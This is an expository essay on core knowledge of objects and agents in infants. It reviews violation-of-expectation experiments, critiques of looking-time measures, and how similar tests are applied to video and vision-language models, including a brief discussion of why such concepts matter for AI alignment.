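# Testing whether AI systems acquire infant-like core concepts of objects and agents

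## What core knowledge is and why it is tested in AI systems

Core knowledge is the thesis in developmental psychology that humans have early, specialised systems for representing a few basic domains, including physical objects and agents (things that move to pursue goals, not only because something pushes them). Psychologists built much of the case for it by showing infants events that should be impossible and timing how long they looked. Researchers now run similar tests on AI models, many of which learn from video, to find out whether they also come to treat the world as made up of objects and agents.

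An infant who finds it odd that a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out must have picked out the ball as one object, distinct from the floor and the screen. The infant must also take the ball to exist while it is hidden, and have some idea of where it was heading and when it should emerge. The ball may have stopped behind the screen, though, so the event breaks a principle only when someone lifts the screen and shows an empty floor. A video model's input is a grid of colour values for each frame, and once the screen covers the ball, none of those values belongs to the ball. The empty floor can conflict with the model's predictions only if the model's internal state kept representing the ball while it was hidden.

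### The thesis

In *Core knowledge*, the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the human mind has a small number of separable systems, on which later skills and beliefs build. They reject two older views, that a single learning system finds regularities in whatever it encounters and that evolution has equipped us with a great many special-purpose mechanisms. Each core system has principles that pick out the things in its domain and support inferences about what those things will do. Each also has characteristic limits, which provide much of the evidence for these systems. Infants can keep track of only about three objects at once, and adults in attention experiments manage three or four, which Spelke and Kinzler take as a sign that the same system is at work at both ages.

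Lists of core knowledge domains vary. Spelke and Kinzler named four (objects, agents, number, and the geometry of places) and proposed a possible fifth for social partners. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, defended three (objects, agents and number). Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six by separating places from geometry and adding social beings. Objects and agents appear on every list. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, also group these two as domains of things we can perceive, unlike the more abstract domains of number and geometry. Both appear in ordinary video, so they are the natural domains to test in a model.

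Core knowledge of objects consists of a few principles. An object is cohesive, so it moves as one connected, bounded whole. It is continuous, so it travels along an unbroken path. It is solid, so no other object can occupy the same space at the same time. It also affects other objects only by touching them. Object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight, fits naturally with continuity, since an object on an unbroken path cannot stop existing partway along. Core knowledge lacks much of what adults know about objects. For example, Spelke reports that ten-month-olds who see a toy duck and a shoe emerge by turns from behind one screen do not expect to find two objects there.

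Infants expect an agent to act towards a goal and to take an efficient route to it. In 2007, Spelke and Kinzler wrote that agents, as infants represent them, need not move on continuous paths or touch one another to interact, unlike objects. In Spelke's later account, agents, like objects, cannot pass through walls or teleport, but they differ from objects in that they cause their own movements and direct them at something.

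Spelke places all these systems between perception and belief. Like vision, they run automatically and unconsciously, but they represent properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind a reach.

### Piaget, and learning from experience

Jean Piaget, whose stage theory dominated the study of early cognitive development for much of the twentieth century, thought infants had no such start. *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (Piaget, 1955) describes the infant's first world as a flow of images centred on the infant's own activity, with no permanent objects. In Piaget's account, the child applies familiar patterns of action, such as sucking, looking and grasping, to whatever is at hand (assimilation) and adjusts them when things do not fit (accommodation). As these patterns multiply and become coordinated, the child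 comes to treat things as existing independently of its own actions.

Piaget's main evidence came from how infants search for hidden objects. Infants younger than eight or nine months typically do not look for a toy they have just watched someone hide, and for some months afterwards they may look where they last found it. Johnson (2020), in *Object Concept*, retells Piaget's story about one of his daughters, aged fifteen months, who had just seen him in the garden. When asked where papa was, she pointed to his office window.

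An infant may know where a hidden toy is but be unable to organise a reach for it, so psychologists looked for tests that need no reaching. Action does seem to make some difference, though. In one experiment that Johnson describes, infants of ten and eleven months searched correctly for a hidden toy more often when they crawled around a box to get it than when a parent carried them. If Piaget was right that the object concept comes from action, a model that only watches video lacks the main source of that concept. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises a related doubt in its title.

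Another rival view, which Spelke and Kinzler trace from Locke and Hume to modern neural network theorists, is that general learning from experience produces the object concept along with everything else, so watching could be enough. Some infant evidence supports this. Johnson reports that four-month-olds look ahead to where a hidden ball will emerge less often than six-month-olds do, but that a few trials of watching the ball with nothing in its way bring them up to about the older infants' level. The gain fades within half an hour, so lasting knowledge would presumably take many such encounters. Experience is probably not the full explanation, however. Five-week-old macaques look ahead about as often as four-month-old humans and then improve much faster. Accumulated hours of looking would not predict this difference, and Johnson suggests that it arises because the monkeys' cortex matures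 faster. He concludes that no single account covers the evidence.

AI researchers have a similar dispute. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton lists space, objects and multiple agents among the things that developers should stop trying to build into AI systems, and recommends general methods that keep improving with more computation. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) quote this passage in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* and disagree with it. They argue that language models are brittle because they acquired complex skills without the simple ones that ground them in humans. They do not blame the architecture, and propose supplying the missing knowledge through large amounts of synthetic training data. Their evidence comes from GPT-4o and other models of its generation, which developers have long since replaced, so it supports their claim better for those models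 than for language models in general.

### Present, innate, specialised

Participants in these disputes often treat three separate questions as one: whether a learner has the concept of an object, whether the concept is innate, and whether a specialised system produces it.

Spelke (1994) offered a strict test for whether the concept is present. A creature knows something about its surroundings when it systematically uses that knowledge to infer properties it cannot perceive. Expecting a hidden ball to be behind the screen would meet this test. Carey requires more, because a baby could learn that when one bounded shape disappears edge-first behind another, a similar shape usually appears on the far side. That rule predicts the ball's return without referring to objects. For Carey, the concept must be used for more than such predictions. For example, infants who have seen crackers go into two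 buckets keep a running model of what each contains and use it to decide which bucket to crawl to. Her concern applies even more strongly to a video model, because its developers trained it to predict which shapes appear where.

Whether core knowledge is innate depends partly on how innateness is defined. Carey calls a representation innate if learning did not produce the mechanism that identifies the things it represents. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke revised her definition to call a system innate if it is present and working on the infant's first effective informational encounters with the things it applies to. Neither definition requires infants to be born with a full set of adult beliefs. But both are hard to test because, as Carey grants, most of the evidence about objects comes from infants at least two months old, and most of the evidence about agents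 comes from infants at least five months old. Both groups have had plenty of time to learn.

Carey's case for innateness is therefore indirect. Newly hatched chicks represent objects, so evolution can build such a system. Two-month-olds have seen things disappear behind barriers thousands of times and have probably never seen a rod go into a cylinder, yet they begin to apply the same constraints to both kinds of event at the same age. If they learned about each kind of event separately, they should begin at different ages. Johnson draws the opposite conclusion from studies of newborns. Most suggest that newborns do not perceive partly hidden objects as complete, and he argues that without this ability they can have no working object concept. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution leaves out how it develops in any individual. Spelke answers that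 their standard is impossible to meet because it treats every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until someone rules it out.

Carey also argued that she knew of no proposed learning mechanism that could build representations of objects or agents from perceptual ingredients in a creature without language. If a network trained on unlabelled video developed such representations, its way of learning would be a candidate. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested one video model and concluded that the results challenge the idea that core knowledge has to be hardwired. That follows if the model really has the concept, but it wouldn't show that infants learn the concept, since they may not get it the same way a network does.

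Researchers also disagree about whether the system is specialised. Carey holds that a dedicated mechanism handles only objects, just as the mechanism that computes depth from the two eyes' images does not compute pitch. Mandler (2011), in *A leaner nativist solution to the origin of concepts*, agrees that infants have innate conceptual machinery but thinks that a single mechanism, which reduces spatial and temporal information to a few simple concepts, may be enough. Specialisation also need not be innate, since a network could start with no separate machinery for objects and develop some in training.

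### The test and the models

Most of the evidence on both infants and models comes from violation of expectation, a test that compares the response to an event that breaks a principle with the response to a matched event that respects it. In infants, the response measured is usually looking time. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, argue that longer looking at the impossible event shows that infants had the relevant expectation, applied it to the scene, and were surprised when it failed, but only if suitable controls rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for familiar sights. In a test of novelty, by contrast, infants look longer at something merely because they have not seen it before. Margoni and colleagues add that a positive result typically does not reveal much about how infants acquired the expectation. Paulus (2022) argues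 that the method rests on so many questionable assumptions that infant psychology should abandon it.

How researchers apply the test to AI depends on the kind of model. Pixel predictors forecast the colour values of missing or future frames, and a researcher can measure how much the forecast differs from the actual frames. Latent predictors, such as Meta's V-JEPA, predict a learned internal description of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. Video generators produce video from text, an image or earlier frames, so a researcher can start a ball rolling towards a screen and see what the generator puts on the other side. Vision-language models take images or video along with text and respond in text, so a researcher can ask whether the event shown was possible.

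Other models have object representations built in. Spelke describes a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that infants' object knowledge works like the physics engine in a video game. At each time step, the engine takes a list of objects, each with a size, rough shape, mass, position and motion, and computes where they will be at the next step. It can be run forwards to predict where a hidden ball is, or backwards, as a statistical inference from what is visible, to estimate unseen properties such as weight. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* describes such models as a possible computational version of the core knowledge hypothesis. When one of them passes a test, that is evidence that its format is adequate for the task, but not that a learner would arrive at the format unaided, because the designers built it in.

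Carey cautions that an infant's success at a task supports the claim that the infant has the capacity being tested, but failure is weaker evidence that the capacity is missing. The infant may fail because of limited memory or attention. The same caution should apply to models, since a vision-language model may fail because it misread the video.

### Default ontologies and alignment

An ontology is an inventory of the kinds of thing there are. A learner's default ontology is the set of basic kinds, such as objects and agents, that it uses to divide up the world without being told to. A model might instead predict most video clips fairly well by tracking patches of texture, or by using templates that lump a person together with the chair the person is sitting in. Nothing inside it would then correspond to what people mean by "person" or "chair".

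Whether AI systems acquire core concepts of objects and agents matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, because instructions and values refer to objects and people. Suppose a company tells a warehouse robot to keep clear of workers, but the robot's model represents a worker only as a person-shaped region of the current image. When a worker steps behind a shelf, the region disappears and the robot no longer slows down for them. The robot is still following the instruction as its model represents it, and tests in which every worker stays in view would miss this fault.

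It helps if the model has a representation of the worker that people can find, for example with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal states. For people to rely on the representation, it should still work when the lighting, viewpoint or setting changes, and the model's behaviour should depend on it. A representation that a probe can read but the robot never uses will not keep anyone safe. If very different learners developed much the same concepts of objects and agents, these representations would probably be easier to find, because a method that worked on one model would have a fair chance of working on the next.

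This could offer only limited reassurance. A system can represent people accurately and still act against them. Infant-like concepts are also much coarser than the concepts that human values involve. Spelke notes that newborns attend equally to the movements of a human and of a hen. A model could therefore match young infants on every test of agency and still have no concept of a human being in particular.

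## Infant experiments on objects

### The rotating screen

Before the 1980s, psychologists who wanted to test object permanence without requiring infants to reach mostly checked whether infants looked ahead to where a hidden object should reappear. But an infant whose eyes kept moving along the same path would pass without knowing that the object still existed. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) designed a test to rule out this explanation. They reasoned that if infants are surprised when a screen moves through the place where a hidden box stands, they must believe the box is still there.

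Twenty-one infants took part, with an average age of five months and twelve days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen hinged at its base, like a drawbridge. There was no box during familiarisation. The screen started flat on the floor, pointing towards the infant, swung up and over through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. This cycle took about twelve seconds and repeated until the infant looked away for two seconds, which ended the trial. Trials continued until the infant looked only about half as long as at the start, which took about seven trials on average. This procedure is called habituation.

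The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen, where the infant could see it, and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and two displays that were identical except that only one contained the box. When the screen reached the box, they changed the lighting so that the infant saw the display without it. They made the same switch during familiarisation so that any flicker would already be familiar.

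Infants often look longer at things they have not seen before, so Baillargeon and colleagues designed the test so that a preference for novelty would count against their hypothesis. The infants had watched the 180-degree movement until they lost interest, while the 120-degree movement was new to them. If they forgot the hidden box, they should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event they saw first (p = 0.0004).

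To test whether infants simply prefer larger movements, the experimenters showed 22 other infants the same movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants. The effect appeared in the four-and-a-half-month-olds and in the three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

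An infant must understand both object permanence and solidity to be surprised by the impossible event. If the infants had not been surprised, the result would not have shown which of the two they lacked. The same is true when a model fails this kind of test.

### Hidden parts and hidden paths

Most objects in view are partly hidden, so a learner has to work out which visible pieces belong together. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, habituated four-month-olds to a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends showing. They then took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap where the block had been. The test relies on novelty, because infants who had perceived the two ends as one rod should find the broken rod new.

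When first shown the broken rod, infants looked 32.2 seconds longer than they had on the last habituation trial, compared with 0.6 seconds longer for the whole rod. In a comparison group that had seen only the top piece move during habituation, looking time rose by about 8 seconds for both rods. The preference for the broken rod came mainly from the first pair of test trials and was gone by the second pair.

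When the rod stayed still, infants looked about equally at the whole and broken rods, even though the rod's visible ends were the same colour and lined up. They did look longer when the parts that had been visible were changed, so they had not ignored the rod. Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants see a still rod as continuing behind the block, but in no definite way. Infants did no better with a triangle, despite its simple and regular shape. A vision model that joined the ends of a still rod because their colours matched would therefore behave more like an adult than like a four-month-old.

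Other experiments hid part of an object's path. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind two screens but never appeared in the gap between them. A single object on an unbroken path would have appeared there. When the screens came down, the infants looked longer at one rod than at two, as if they had worked out that there must be two. Further experiments used one wide screen, so the only clue to the number of objects was whether the object emerged too early or too late for its speed. The infants gave no sign of using that clue.

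*Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) reported that young infants reason in line with continuity and solidity but not gravity or inertia. In one of its experiments, described in *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998), four-month-olds first saw a ball held above a gap in a raised surface. In another, infants of only two and a half months reacted when an object seemed to roll through an obstacle behind a screen. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) similarly found that infants of six and ten months expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path, but infants of four and six months did not expect it to keep moving smoothly in the same direction.

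This split is part of the argument for core knowledge. Continuity and solidity are central to what adults mean by an object, whereas an object that swerves or hangs in the air is still an object. If infants were only learning the regularities they met most often, it would be surprising for them not to expect unsupported objects to fall, since they see things fall all the time.

### Support, and rules that are wrong

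Infants learn about falling in stages. In an experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, a gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed where it was. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when the box hung in mid-air, but not if the hand kept hold of it. The box was in full view, so the infants did not have to work out where a hidden object would come to rest. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that young infants' reasoning does not respect gravity.

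By about six and a half months, infants expect a box to stay up if at least half of its bottom rests on something. At about eight months, they accept less support if it is under the middle. They don't consider the shape of the whole box until about thirteen months, when they recognize that an L-shaped box may tip over even with half its bottom supported.

Infants judge physical events by rules that they later revise, and until they do, some possible events surprise them. Seven-and-a-half-month-olds look longer at a box that balances with only its middle third on a narrow support. Two-and-a-half-month-olds have an even cruder rule about screens. They expect any object behind any screen to be hidden, and are surprised when it shows through a window at the bottom of the screen. A model that had learned physics perfectly would therefore not respond as infants do, so researchers have to decide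 whether they want it to match infants or physics.

Baillargeon and DeJong taught eleven-month-olds the thirteen-month rule. They showed the infants three pairs of events in which an uneven box fell when its smaller end was on the support and stayed up when its larger end was. The infants then looked longer at a new L-shaped box that stayed up with its smaller end on the support. When the experimenters reversed the outcomes in the lessons, infants looked equally long at the two displays. Margoni and colleagues take this to mean that infants adopt a new rule only if they can make sense of it using what they already know. A learner that merely counted which outcome went with which position should have learned the reversed rule just as easily.

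### Uneven knowledge

Infants can take account of an object's feature, such as its height, in one kind of event but not in another. At about three and a half months, they are surprised when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen. They do not react to a tall object disappearing into a short container until about seven and a half months, under a short cover until about twelve months, or inside a short tube until about fourteen. Infants of four and a half to five months notice if an object changes shape behind a screen but not if it does so while buried in sand. Infants do not notice changes of pattern behind a screen until about seven and a half months, or changes of colour until eleven and a half.

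According to Margoni and colleagues, infants expect objects to persist with all their properties but initially leave most of those properties out of their representation of an event. An infant who has not recorded the heights of the object and the container has no reason to be surprised. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can explain any failure by saying that infants left out the relevant feature. Carey argued from matching ages that infants do not learn the basic constraints separately for each kind of event, but the widely spaced ages here suggest that they do learn about height separately for each kind.

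Toddlers' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the infant results. Hood's *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* describes search tasks modelled on the 1992 experiments of Spelke and her colleagues. Two-year-olds fail these tasks, searching as if they could not use solidity and support to work out where the object must be. Young infants may fail to search because they cannot yet organise a reach, but this is unlikely to explain the toddlers' failure, since two-year-olds can easily lift a cloth and grasp a toy.

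One possible explanation is that searching demands more than looking. To search correctly, a child must work out where the object is before seeing it. In a looking test, the child can notice that something is wrong after the screen comes down. Margoni and colleagues distinguish these two ways of processing an event, and think that infants do both, depending on the situation. If the two-year-olds' problem is with prediction, infants may have a concept of solidity that they can use to check an outcome but not yet to guide an action. That would be weaker knowledge than "understands solidity" implies.

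### What looking time measures

These conclusions depend on infants looking longer at impossible events because they are impossible. Several psychologists have argued that they do not, and most of the debate has been about the rotating-screen test. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, point out that infants may prefer something familiar to something new if they have not finished taking it in. The impossible event in the rotating-screen test contains the familiar movement, so a preference for the familiar would produce the result that Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman found.

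They express this as a simple model. Let L be the infant's general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the screen's movement since familiarisation, B the effect of a change in whether the block is present, and P the effect of impossibility. Each effect counts as positive if the change or impossibility is there and negative if it is not. After familiarisation with the 180-degree movement and no block, the predictions are:

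- possible event: L + S + B − P
- impossible event: L − S + B + P

The difference in looking time between the two test events is 2P − 2S. A positive P, which would mean surprise, makes infants look longer at the impossible event, but so does a negative S, which would mean they prefer the movement they already know. Two test events after a single kind of familiarisation cannot separate these explanations.

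Bogartz and colleagues therefore habituated three groups of twelve infants to three different events and tested every infant on all of those events and one more. These are the average looking times in seconds:

| Habituated to | 180°, no block | 120°, block (possible) | 180°, block (impossible) | 120°, no block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180°, no block | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| 120°, block | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
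| 180°, block | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

The top row repeats the original experiment, and the infants looked longer at the possible event, although the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole table, infants looked longest when both the movement and the block had changed. Adding P to the model explained almost nothing more (p = 0.92). Infants who habituated to the impossible event also took no longer to lose interest than those who habituated to possible events, although one would expect a surprising event to hold their attention from the start.

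In a second experiment, 52 infants saw either three or seven familiarisation trials. They preferred the familiar movement after three trials but not after seven. Infants who had seen the 180-degree movement three times looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had seen it seven times looked longer at the possible one. Changing the number of familiarisation trials could therefore produce the original result or reverse it.

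Other critics reached similar conclusions. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer found that infants looked longer at the impossible event without any familiarisation, and preferred a 180-degree movement to a 112-degree one when there was no block. The researchers concluded that infants like motion. Cohen and Cashon found that well-habituated older infants looked longer at what was new, with no sign that impossibility affected their looking. Schilling reproduced the original result, but when he familiarised infants with the shorter movement instead, they looked longer at the possible event. Haith suggested that some results might come from artefacts or brief afterimages of the hidden object.

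### Replies and later controls

The 1985 control experiment answers part of this objection. With the box out of the screen's path, neither event is impossible, so P drops out of the model and only the preference for the familiar movement remains. Infants in the control and main experiments habituated for the same number of trials, about 7.3, so both groups should have had the same preference for the familiar movement, but overall the control infants had none. In Bogartz and colleagues' study, infants also no longer preferred the familiar movement after seven trials. Bogartz and colleagues reply that infants process events at different speeds, so an average can hide some who prefer the familiar movement and others who prefer the new one. That may be so, but it would explain the 1985 results only if the mixture happened to differ between the two groups.

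Among three-and-a-half-month-olds, the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event, but the infants who failed to habituate did not. This also counts against the explanation that infants looked longer because they had not finished processing the 180-degree movement. If that were the reason, slow habituators should have shown the effect most strongly.

Margoni and colleagues give more weight to experiments in which familiarity cannot explain the results. The infants who saw a box hanging in mid-air had no familiarisation trials, so neither event was more familiar from earlier in the session. The box stayed still in both events after the hand let go, so a preference for motion cannot explain the result either.

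Another group of experiments changed what infants knew about how the trick worked. Five-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window without appearing in it. But if the experimenters first showed them two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally at this event and a matching one with short rabbits. Presumably they had worked out that one rabbit went behind the screen and another came out. Bogartz and two colleagues had earlier proposed that infants process only the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, and so notice the window only when the rabbit is tall. Margoni and colleagues are probably right to find this far-fetched, because infants who saw the two events in alternation would have to keep overlooking a window about seven times the size of the rabbit's face.

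Studies conflict more directly on whether swapping the familiarisation and test events changes how long infants look. Bogartz and colleagues predict that it does not, because the change is the same size in both directions, and their own data fit this. Newcombe and colleagues found that it does. Their five-month-olds repeatedly watched someone bury an object in sand and dig it up from the same place, and then looked longer when it came up somewhere else. Infants who saw the impossible event first did not look longer at the change. If infants were comparing stored and current images, the order should not have mattered.

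How infants handle an object also depends on what they have seen it do. At eleven months, those who had seen an object pass through an obstacle tended to bang it, while those who had seen one hang in the air tended to drop it. Familiarity might explain why an infant picks up one toy rather than another, but not why the infant tests the particular principle the toy seemed to break. This is good evidence for expectations about solidity and support in the second half of the first year. It is weaker evidence about three-month-olds, who can't yet explore objects in this way, and the theory of core knowledge depends more on findings at that age.

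For those younger infants, the rotating-screen result is too disputed to be strong evidence by itself. The case for early continuity and solidity is stronger because it comes from many different displays, and critics need a new low-level explanation for nearly every one. Even Bogartz and colleagues conceded that they had trouble explaining experiments on infant arithmetic, in which infants look longer when an experimenter adds a second object behind a screen and the screen then comes down to show only one. Margoni and colleagues are not neutral either, since one of them, Baillargeon, ran many of the experiments they defend. The groups of infants are also small, often between 12 and 22, and a difference of a few seconds between groups of that size can easily be chance. The moving-rod result is less vulnerable to the familiarity objection, because Kellman and Spelke's control groups, who had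 habituated to fully visible still rods, looked longer at whichever rod was new.

### Pupils and gaze

Total looking time is a single number for a whole trial, so it does not show what the infant was looking at or when the infant noticed that something was wrong. Pupil size can help with timing. Pupils respond mainly to changes in light, but they also widen a little when something unexpected happens. An eye tracker measures them many times a second, so researchers can see how soon after an event the response begins, as long as they match the brightness of the two displays. Timing alone would not settle the argument over the rotating screen, because the possible and impossible events begin to differ when the screen reaches the box, which is also when the familiar and unfamiliar movements begin to differ.

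Recording gaze region by region shows whether infants looked at the parts of the scene that matter. If an infant never looked at the box before the screen hid it, a failure to react is weak evidence about object permanence. Gaze can also reveal an inference as it happens, whereas looking time at the end of a trial can show only that infants noticed something odd. Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues showed infants of twelve and nineteen months a snake and a ball with identical red tops. Both went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible. When the snake then came out from behind the screen, the ball had to be in the cup. Infants who more often shifted their gaze from the snake to the cup at that moment were more surprised when the ball later came out from behind the screen instead.

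Looking ahead to the right place is good evidence that an infant has made a prediction. But Margoni and colleagues note that an infant may expect an outcome without bothering to look where it will happen, so a failure to look ahead is only weak evidence that the infant made no prediction. Studies of anticipatory looking have had mixed results, and small changes in the task seem to make a large difference.

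None of these studies gives a scale of surprise, because differences in looking time also depend on the display, the number of trials and chance. If infants look ten seconds longer at an object passing through a wall and five seconds longer at one floating in the air, the wall event did not necessarily surprise them twice as much, or even more. Infant data can suggest which event in a matched pair should be more surprising to a model, but not how large the difference should be.

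## Infant experiments on agents

Psychologists study infants' understanding of agents mostly with the looking-time methods they use for objects, so the dispute over what looking time measures applies here too. A further problem is that goals aren't visible, so an infant who looks longer when a hand does something new may have noticed only that the hand moved differently.

### Cues to agency

Infants have to see something as an agent before they can work out its goal. A face or hands may be enough, but infants also treat boxes and furry blobs as agents if the objects behave in the right way.

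One sign of an agent is movement that starts without a push. In 2005, Luo and Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that slid by itself towards one of two objects. The infants looked longer when the box later went to the other object than when it went to the same one, as if they had taken the first object to be its goal. When the box had a long handle, so that someone out of sight might have been moving it, they looked equally long in both cases. The psychologist Woodward cites this study as evidence that infants' response to an unfamiliar thing depends on signs that it is animate.

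A thing can also seem like an agent because it responds to others. In 1998, Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Carey put twelve-month-olds in front of a furry object with no face. The infants turned to look where it turned if it had beeped and flashed in response to their sounds and movements, but not if it had done so at random.

Efficiency is a less obvious cue, because it depends on the surroundings as well as on the movement. A curved path is efficient if a wall blocks the straight one, but not if the floor is clear. To use this cue, an infant has to compare what the agent did with what it could have done.

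In daily life the cues usually occur together. A parent who crosses the room to a crying baby starts moving without a push, responds to the baby and takes a sensible route, so it is hard to tell which cues infants depend on outside the laboratory.

### The reaching hand

The standard test of whether infants see an action as aimed at something comes from experiments Woodward published in 1998. In the procedure described in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants watched a hand reach out, grasp one of two toys and stay there until the trial ended. The hand reached for the same toy on every trial until the infants habituated. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions and showed two test events. In one, the hand took a new path to the same toy; in the second, it took the old path to the other toy.

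Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, and five-month-olds showed a weaker form of the effect. If infants had remembered only the arm's movement, they should have looked longer at the new path, because the reach for the other toy repeated a movement they had already watched many times.

Woodward's tests with inanimate objects are evidence against the explanation that infants looked longer at the event with the new toy because they preferred its familiar movement, as they might have with the rotating screen. Nine-month-olds saw the same events with an object about the size of an arm, which touched the toy, and did not look longer when it went to the other toy. Six-month-olds also did not look longer when an object with finger-like parts moved in to grasp the other toy. A preference for familiar movements should have appeared in both groups. Another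 of the experiments ruled out the possibility that infants were reacting to how the toy looked with a hand partly covering it.

A simpler explanation is that a touch draws attention to the toy, so infants learn to associate the hand with it. Woodward rejects this in a later review because infants do not respond to the change of toy in the same way when a person's action is ambiguous. Infants may also have found the inanimate objects so strange that they did not notice which toy was involved. Luo and Baillargeon's result counts against this, since both of their boxes were strange but infants attributed a goal to only one.

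Infants may need some experience of acting before they see reaching in this way. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up unaided, look equally long at the two test events. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave infants of this age Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys by swiping at them. After a few minutes of this, the infants looked longer when an actor reached for the other toy. This fits Piaget's view that concepts come from action.

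Researchers have had less success in showing that infants use goals to predict what will happen. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that eleven-month-olds who had seen a hand reach for one toy looked ahead to that toy's new location after the toys changed places. Ganglmayer (2019) describes a series of experiments that included an attempt to repeat this result, first with 144 twelve-month-olds and then with 104 more participants, including eleven-month-olds. The infants did not look ahead to the familiar toy in its new place in any of the experiments, but looked where the earlier movement had gone. Ganglmayer also describes a study with an animated fish in which only three-year-olds and adults reliably anticipated the correct goal, while two-year-olds anticipated both the goal and the old path. Elsner and Adam's (2021) review, *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, is more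 favourable, concluding that infants can predict the goal of a simple action within the first year.

The conflict resembles the one over solidity, where infants notice impossible outcomes but two-year-olds search in the wrong place. Infants may recognise that a reach has ended at a different object even if they did not use the object to predict the reach.

### The detour with no obstacle

In 1995, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested whether twelve-month-olds expect agents to move efficiently. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block. The small circle then either went straight across, which the infants had not seen before, or jumped as it had when the block was there. The infants looked longer at the jump.

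The infants could have looked longer at the jump just because it was familiar, so a control group saw the same jump with the block off to one side, out of the way. The jump was equally familiar to these infants, but they did not look longer at it than at the straight path. The two groups differed in whether they had seen a reason for the jump.

Infants could still pass this test without any idea of a goal if they expected things to move in a straight line unless blocked. The control infants would have learned from the start that this circle broke that rule, so they would have had no reason to expect either path.

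An experiment in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* is harder to explain with a rule about straight lines. Infants watched an agent repeatedly go round a wall to reach the only object in the scene. The researchers then moved that object and added another. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the added object than when it went to the original one in its new place. The rule would not predict this difference, because it does not favour either object. A comparison group saw the same curved path without the wall, because the researchers reasoned that a pointless detour gives no evidence of a goal.

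*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports a similar test of 24 twelve-month-olds. A helper removed an obstacle from an agent's path, and the agent then either went straight to its object or made a needless detour. The infants looked longer at the detour. The data were about 324 times as probable if infants react to inefficiency as if they do not (a ratio called the Bayes factor). In an earlier experiment with the same materials, infants of this age gave no sign of understanding that the helper was making things easier for the agent, so they seem to have understood the agent's goal but not the help it received.

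### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) had reported that much younger infants both understand helping and like those who help. Infants of six and ten months watched a live puppet show in which a shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the infants both characters, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. The result suggested that even before infants can talk, they judge how others treat a third party, and some psychologists took it as evidence of an innate moral core.

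Scarf and colleagues (2012) offered the simpler explanation that infants like whichever character they associate with the climber bouncing at the top of the hill. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against social cues and concluded that infants' preferences depended on whether the climber's eyes pointed towards its goal. If the eyes rolled loosely, infants might not see that the climber was trying to reach a goal.

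Other laboratories had mixed results. In 2018, Margoni and Surian combined 26 published and unpublished studies and found an overall preference for helpful characters. But they found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in independent ones, and warned that researchers might have left negative results unpublished.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with 32 infants aged fourteen to sixteen months. They used animations made by Woo and Hamlin, and began the main experiment only after Hamlin had approved their procedure. Sixteen of the infants reached for the helper, compared with 23 of 32 when Woo and Hamlin used the same animations in their own laboratory. Schlingloff and colleagues note that their infants' looking time fell by only 22% over the six trials, whereas Hamlin's earlier studies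 had required a 50% drop, so the infants may not have seen enough of the characters. However, infants whose looking time fell further were no more likely to choose the helper.

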